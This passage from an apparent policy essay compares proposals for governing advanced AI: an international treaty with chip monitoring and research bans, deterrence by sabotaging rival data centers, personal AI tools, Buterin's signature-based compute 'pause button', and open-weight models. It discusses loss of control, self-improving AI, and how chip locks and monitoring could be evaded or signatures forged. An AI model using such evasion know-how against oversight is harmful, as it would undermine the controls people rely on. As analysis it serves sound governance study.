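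Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that it would be relatively easy to track where chips are and whether they are on. He thought it would take more research to find out what the chips are doing, and still more to do so without exposing state secrets. He also thought a deal has to cover a very large majority of chips but not all of them, because a secret data center would then be small compared with the rest. Scher and colleagues disagree, at least for a complete halt, arguing that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, whatever share of the total that is. Their position makes more sense for their own treaty, because the monitored chips would not be training anything that could keep ahead of the hidden ones.

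The treaty would also ban some AI research, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea." They think the ban is necessary because better methods let developers get the same capability from less compute. They rely on an estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year.

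At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, in five years. It would fall below the treaty's monitoring threshold after a little over four years. Suppose, roughly, that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only three days to reach 4 × 10²¹. To preserve the two-year delay, the treaty would have to lower its limit to less than a tenth of one chip, and inspectors would have to check ordinary computers.

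The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time between five and 14 months. After five years, the same capability could therefore take anything from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²² FLOP. At the higher figure, the run would still need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

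Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This assumes people do the research. If AI can do much of it, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be more invasive. In 2025, they believed their plan would work if governments adopted it then. In November 2026, Axios described far more capable internal models, which are a reason to doubt that the plan would still work.

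The US and China would be the first members of the council in charge of the treaty, and each could also verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years, so the treaty has to cover every country. Countries that stayed out could not have AI chips or the means to make them. Anyone who tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, other action to disrupt the work. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed giving more of the job to an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs.

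The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues say that even one such failure with superintelligence would be too many. Krueger would get rid of advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues would keep them so that people can go on using existing AI. They accept that this would let a country that broke their proposed treaty move quickly, whereas rebuilding the chip industry might take it a decade or more.

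They also admit that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared control would reduce the risk of misuse. Unlike a central AGI project, the treaty would not leave its enforcers with superintelligence, which is an important advantage.

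Mattila's objection to the authority that Krueger's plan would give governments is stronger against a treaty that also restricts research. MIRI's reply also gives people less reason to accept the monitoring now if they think superintelligence is decades away or that many competing companies would have it. Having the US and China check each other would protect each of them from the other's cheating, but it would do little to protect their citizens if both governments wanted to use the monitoring against critics at home.

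The treaty would only partly address gradual disempowerment. Holding AI near its present abilities would limit how many people it could replace, but firms and governments could keep replacing people with the systems they already had. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might not lift the ban until they had dealt with unemployment and power concentration. Another possible condition for lifting the ban is a single, globally monitored project to develop AI, which would again raise the question of who controls that project.

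### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no major power would let another seek a monopoly on superintelligence. It would fear that its rival might dominate the world or lose control of the AI, so it would sabotage the project. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centers. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to seek a monopoly. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

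In the example of two states and a penalty, each state would penalize the other, so neither would need a government above it. The rest of the strategy is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home and using AI in the armed forces.

A state can only deter a project it knows about. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can detect rival projects through espionage and because large data centers are hard to hide. Kokotajlo's conversations with security staff at AI companies support the point about espionage, since some told him that China had probably already penetrated their companies. But he also worries about an unmonitored data center with self-improving AI, and a better training method might be harder for spies to detect than a data center.

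What should trigger an attack is also unclear, because AI improves gradually and a bid for monopoly may look like ordinary commercial development. The clearest warning sign in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI that carries out AI research with little human involvement, so that each generation quickly builds a better one. A state might act too late if it waited for proof of this, or attack a harmless project if it acted on suspicion.

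Such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centers far from cities. They also suggest mutual inspections, which would bring the arrangement closer to a treaty. The arrangement could still break down if one country learned to protect its own data centers while remaining able to destroy everyone else's. That would resemble Bostrom's case of the safe first strike.

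This arrangement does not protect citizens from their own government, and it would do very little about gradual automation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize that people could gradually hand over control as they come to depend on AI. But a rival state cannot sabotage thousands of separate decisions to replace staff, and has no obvious reason to want to. The competitive part of the strategy might even speed up automation, because it encourages states to use AI in their economies and armies.

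### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these plans would require. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither step limits how anyone trains AI. Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues nevertheless judged that the US and China were not worried enough to halt development, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build trust and share information.

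The precedents are mixed. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But Bostrom points out that both sides in the Cold War understood the danger of nuclear weapons for decades, and the world still spent well over $10 trillion on them. He warns that a treaty can take decades to negotiate, while a dangerous technology may leave much less time. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that more money should go into verification technology now, because he expects the US and China to want a deal eventually and doubts they will trust each other when they do.

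## Spreading power through personal tools, defensive technology and open models

Treaties and deterrence both leave governments in charge of holding AI back. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments will have less and less reason to use that power for ordinary people. States and companies look after people largely because people earn them money. If AI earns the money instead, they will stop paying for schools, wages and public services, as many oil states have. Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the oil version because oil runs out and AI keeps improving.

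Oil states have differed widely in how much they provide for their people, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman, where public services grew rapidly, with Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed in abject poverty despite similar resource income per person. Eibl and Hertog think such policies reflect how rulers judge the threats to their power. AI police would reduce those threats, so a ruler who grew rich from AI would have less reason to expand public services as Oman did.

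Competition pushes companies in the same direction. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the junior employee whose work it does. Most companies would stop hiring juniors before they fired anyone. As the systems improved, companies would then cut one layer of staff after another, until some boards replaced even the chief executive.

### Keeping people useful

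*The Intelligence Curse* proposes averting AI catastrophes, diffusing AI so that people stay economically useful, and democratizing institutions. It puts averting catastrophes first because disasters create demand for central control. A minor malfunction would probably change little, but an AI-assisted terrorist attack or a rogue AI that killed many people could lead to policies that are politically impossible today. The paper cites the historian Robert Higgs, who argued that powers governments gain in a crisis tend to outlast it.

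Drago and Laine would therefore use technical defenses to make Bostrom's panopticon or a single national AI project unnecessary. Laboratories that make DNA to order would screen customers' requests. Cities would monitor wastewater for fast-spreading germs, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill them. AI would rewrite old, insecure software. No single layer would stop everything, but an attacker would have to get through all of them. Governments would still have to require customer checks for DNA orders and ban making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory, but these powers are much narrower than control over all AI development.

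Drago and Laine also want governments to prepare for redistribution, for example with a public fund that owns shares in automated companies and pays citizens a dividend. But they don't think such institutions would be stable on their own, because the curse could take hold while people were still building them. Voters would be losing their bargaining power just when they needed it to win reforms. Even if they won, they would depend on a government that no longer needed them, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues about redistribution. If people could still earn money for states and companies, those in power would have their own reasons to look after them.

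In the short term, Drago and Laine propose building tools that need a person to direct them, rather than agents that do a whole job. In April 2025, they thought people working with AI could stay ahead of AI alone for at least a few years. On the trend at the time, they noted, AI was almost seven years away from reliably completing month-long software tasks. These estimates now look less secure, since the leading models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

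The plan also has to work under the competition that Drago and Laine describe. In their example of the $10,000 system, keeping people involved slows the work down and makes it worse. They acknowledge that autonomous agents may win in the long run, and that tools that help the most talented people most could increase inequality.

For that later period, Drago and Laine propose personal AI agents, each trained to share one person's judgment and taste. The agent would work, and the person would receive the income and be taxed on it as their own. Employers would choose this agent over a similar one rented directly from an AI company only if the owner's knowledge made it better. If the owner added nothing, the income would depend entirely on a law that reserved it for people. Drago and Laine want such a law, which would stop AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. But relying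 on it brings back the dependence on institutions that their plan was meant to reduce.

Drago and Laine tried to build the personal agents themselves at Workshop Labs, a public benefit corporation where Drago was chief executive and Laine chief technology officer. The company aimed to help people pass on their skills to private AIs under their own control. It said its Garden product would train an AI on a user's emails, documents and calendar and keep updating it. Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines, the AI company run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Drago and Laine now work there.

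Thinking Machines, their new employer, makes a similar case in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It argues that much useful knowledge is local and hard to write down, like a chef's or a shopkeeper's, so a central AI cannot easily collect it. It accepts that chess and mathematics are different, because the goal is clear and the rules are fully known. It also warns that if a company decides an AI's values in a single place, that place becomes "a locus of power to be captured," and it proposes letting users change the model itself instead of only giving it instructions.

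This may protect organizations better than their workers. Thinking Machines talks mostly about organizations owning and customizing AI. A restaurant chain that trained a model on its chefs' work would own the result, and might then need fewer chefs. Workshop Labs had proposed that individuals control the AI, which would matter a lot in a pay negotiation.

### Buterin's defenses

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced his program of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. He thinks most technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but that AI is different enough to need special care. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him objecting to plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope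 that things turn out well.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, preferring those that also spread power. A medieval castle was defensive, but it left the peasants dependent on its lord. His models are instead Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose people long avoided being ruled by states. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. He also lists zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets people prove, for example, that they are citizens without revealing who they are.

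If clean air and fast vaccines could stop an engineered virus from spreading, governments would have less reason to watch every biologist. Good defenses would also make it less dangerous for a country to fall behind.

But much of the pressure to automate is commercial. Better defenses, such as air filters, can protect a country from attack, but they don't help a company that is losing customers to a cheaper automated rival. AI may also give attackers an advantage in some areas. Developers can train an AI to persuade people because they can easily measure whether it has succeeded, while training one to protect people's judgment is much harder. And if copies of one AI cooperate more easily than human employees do, AI will favor very large organizations even if everyone else can defend themselves well.

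Buterin has suggested that people might keep up with AI by merging with it, and he wants to advance brain-computer interfaces, among other technologies. Drago and Laine also favor these interfaces, as long as they don't require surgery, because faster communication would make a person more useful to an AI-assisted team. They admit that the same devices might one day let governments read people's minds.

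### A pause without exemptions

In 2023, Buterin was skeptical of giving a multinational body sole control of the most advanced AI. According to the cryptocurrency site BlockTempo, he wrote that it might become a minimal world government, and that people did not seem to trust any specific way of running one. In his Twitter polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly. His Twitter followers don't represent the general public, but their answer fits the emergency measure he later proposed.

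By January 2025 he was considering the possibility that superintelligence would arrive within five years, and argued that speeding up good technology would not be enough, as Bitcoinist reported. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In December 2025 he argued that building this "pause button" would be more useful than banning new data centers.

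As Windows Central described the design, manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The same signatures would authorize every machine, so the signers could not keep a friendly country's data centers running while stopping everyone else's. The weekly check would also make the scheme too inconvenient to extend to home computers.

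With this kind of coordination, a country that fears being the only one to stop would know that its rivals had stopped too, and an agency could not favor one company. But if all three signatures were necessary, any one of the bodies could shut down industrial AI worldwide. That power would grow as hospitals, banks and electric companies came to depend on AI, and so would the harm caused by a shutdown.

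A government might also secretly order hardware without the trusted chip, or remove the chip. Engineers have proposed a stronger lock, in which thousands of security blocks in each AI chip would each check for a current authorization. But this lock could also check a separate permission for each machine, and whoever controlled the permissions could then choose whose machines run. Preventing favoritism would therefore depend on keeping Buterin's rule that one signature covers all machines.

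Better methods would also weaken the pause over time. Scher and colleagues, in their treaty proposal, use the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continued, it would fall ninefold in two years. After a 90% cut, the remaining tenth of the world's compute could then do about as much as 90% had done before. After a 99% cut, the remaining hundredth could do only as much as 9% had, so the deeper cut would stay effective for longer. Progress on methods would probably slow down, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

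A two-year pause might be very valuable just before someone built superintelligence. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, because there is no obvious moment to start one and the process would resume once the pause ended.

Buterin's readiness to stop AI sets him apart from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement whose name he adapted. In April 2026 he debated one of its founders, Guillaume Verdon. Both camps oppose central control of AI, but e/acc relies on fast progress and open competition to prevent it. That strategy is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that competition is why people lose their influence.

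### Open models

Publishing a model's weights gives people the AI itself. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that without strong open models, the skills needed to train and run AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. Atkins (2026) makes a similar case in *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, saying that Arcee AI, another American developer, started building open models because it cared about ones that developers and businesses "could actually own."

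Open models also have commercial support. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported growing demand from companies for cheaper AI they can adapt and run themselves. Drago and Laine add that open models hold prices down. They worry about AI that costs $20,000 a year, which is cheap for an employer replacing someone but too expensive for most individuals. But commercial support can disappear. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open models, released a closed one in 2026.

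Owning a model is also of limited use without the hardware to run it. Murati's company published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 975 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running Inkling this way takes at least 13 chips, which cost about $400,000 at 2025 prices. Compression, smaller models and rented computers all reduce the cost, though renting makes the user dependent again on the data center's owner. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has highlighted a forecast that compute could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years.

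Training a new model costs far more than running an old one, and independent developers buy compute from the same few suppliers as other developers. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before releasing a product, with Nvidia among the investors, and later signed a large compute deal with Nvidia (Axios, *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*, 2026). If the company stopped publishing its models, users could keep running Inkling, but most could not train a successor.

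Open models also trail the frontier. In December 2026, the best ones were Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This lag matters more when progress is faster. Drago and Laine cite a finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only half as long, which is a nuisance for a business but could be decisive in a cyberattack. Open models are even further behind the models that companies keep to themselves.

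The risk of misuse is a good reason for developers not to close that gap. Thinking Machines points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance. If a model is open, anyone can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it after release.

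Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and retrained the model to see how dangerous a user could make it. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparing a new model with existing open ones is a sensible test, but Inkling passed partly because it was not among the most capable models. A much stronger model would be less likely to pass, so a developer who applied the test strictly would tend to keep open models behind the frontier. Thinking Machines hopes to avoid this by finding out whether training can remove dangerous skills without reducing general ability, which it describes as an unsolved research problem. In the meantime, it would widen access in stages, for example by offering monitored access over the internet or vetting the defenders who may use a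 model.

Companies can also keep their models' discoveries secret. Suppose a company testing an unreleased model found a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. It would probably be right to withhold the method, because publishing it could help attackers before everyone had switched to safer standards. But the company and any officials it chose to brief would then know more than everyone else about weaknesses in other people's security.

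Open models a few months behind could not prevent this. If they caught up, they might find the same weakness, so secrecy would give defenders some time at most. Such a discovery would also affect d/acc, since some of Buterin's defenses rely on cryptography. His pause button, for example, would fail if someone could forge the weekly signatures.

Open models can limit the concentration of power by giving people an alternative when a supplier raises its prices or cuts them off. They offer much less protection against a government or company that has better AI and far more computers. They also don't slow automation, because a firm that wants to replace its staff can do it with an open model, probably more cheaply.

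### Whether people would keep what they owned

Even if most people began with a good share of the AI economy, they might not keep it. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned much of the country's land and dominated its politics before industrialization. Other people built the new industries, and the aristocracy gradually lost its leading position.

Some made-up growth rates show how quickly this could happen. Suppose that, of every 100 units of assets, people hold 90, which grow by 5% a year, and machine-run firms hold 10, which grow by 30%. After ten years, people have about 147 units and the firms about 138, so the human share has fallen from 90% to about 52%. After 20 years, the figures are about 239 and 1,901, and the human share is about 11%. Nobody has taken anything from the people, and they are more than two and a half times as rich as they were at the start,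 but the firms can now outbid them for land, energy and political influence.

Decentralizers can reply that people should own the assets that grow fastest, which is one reason Drago and Laine want to spread AI early. If people had put a third of their wealth into assets that also grew by 30% a year, they would still hold about 76% of all wealth after 20 years. Banning AIs from owning assets would go further, because every machine-run firm would then have human owners. Even then, if a few founders owned the fast-growing 10%, everyone else's share would fall to 11%.

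Drago and Laine argue that keeping people useful is worthwhile even if it doesn't work forever, because a society that is still democratic when human labor loses its value will know more than we do and have better AI to help it decide what to do next. That is a fair reason to want the extra years. But people would have to use those years to secure property and voting rights that could survive without their labor, and Drago and Laine themselves doubt that institutions can do this alone.
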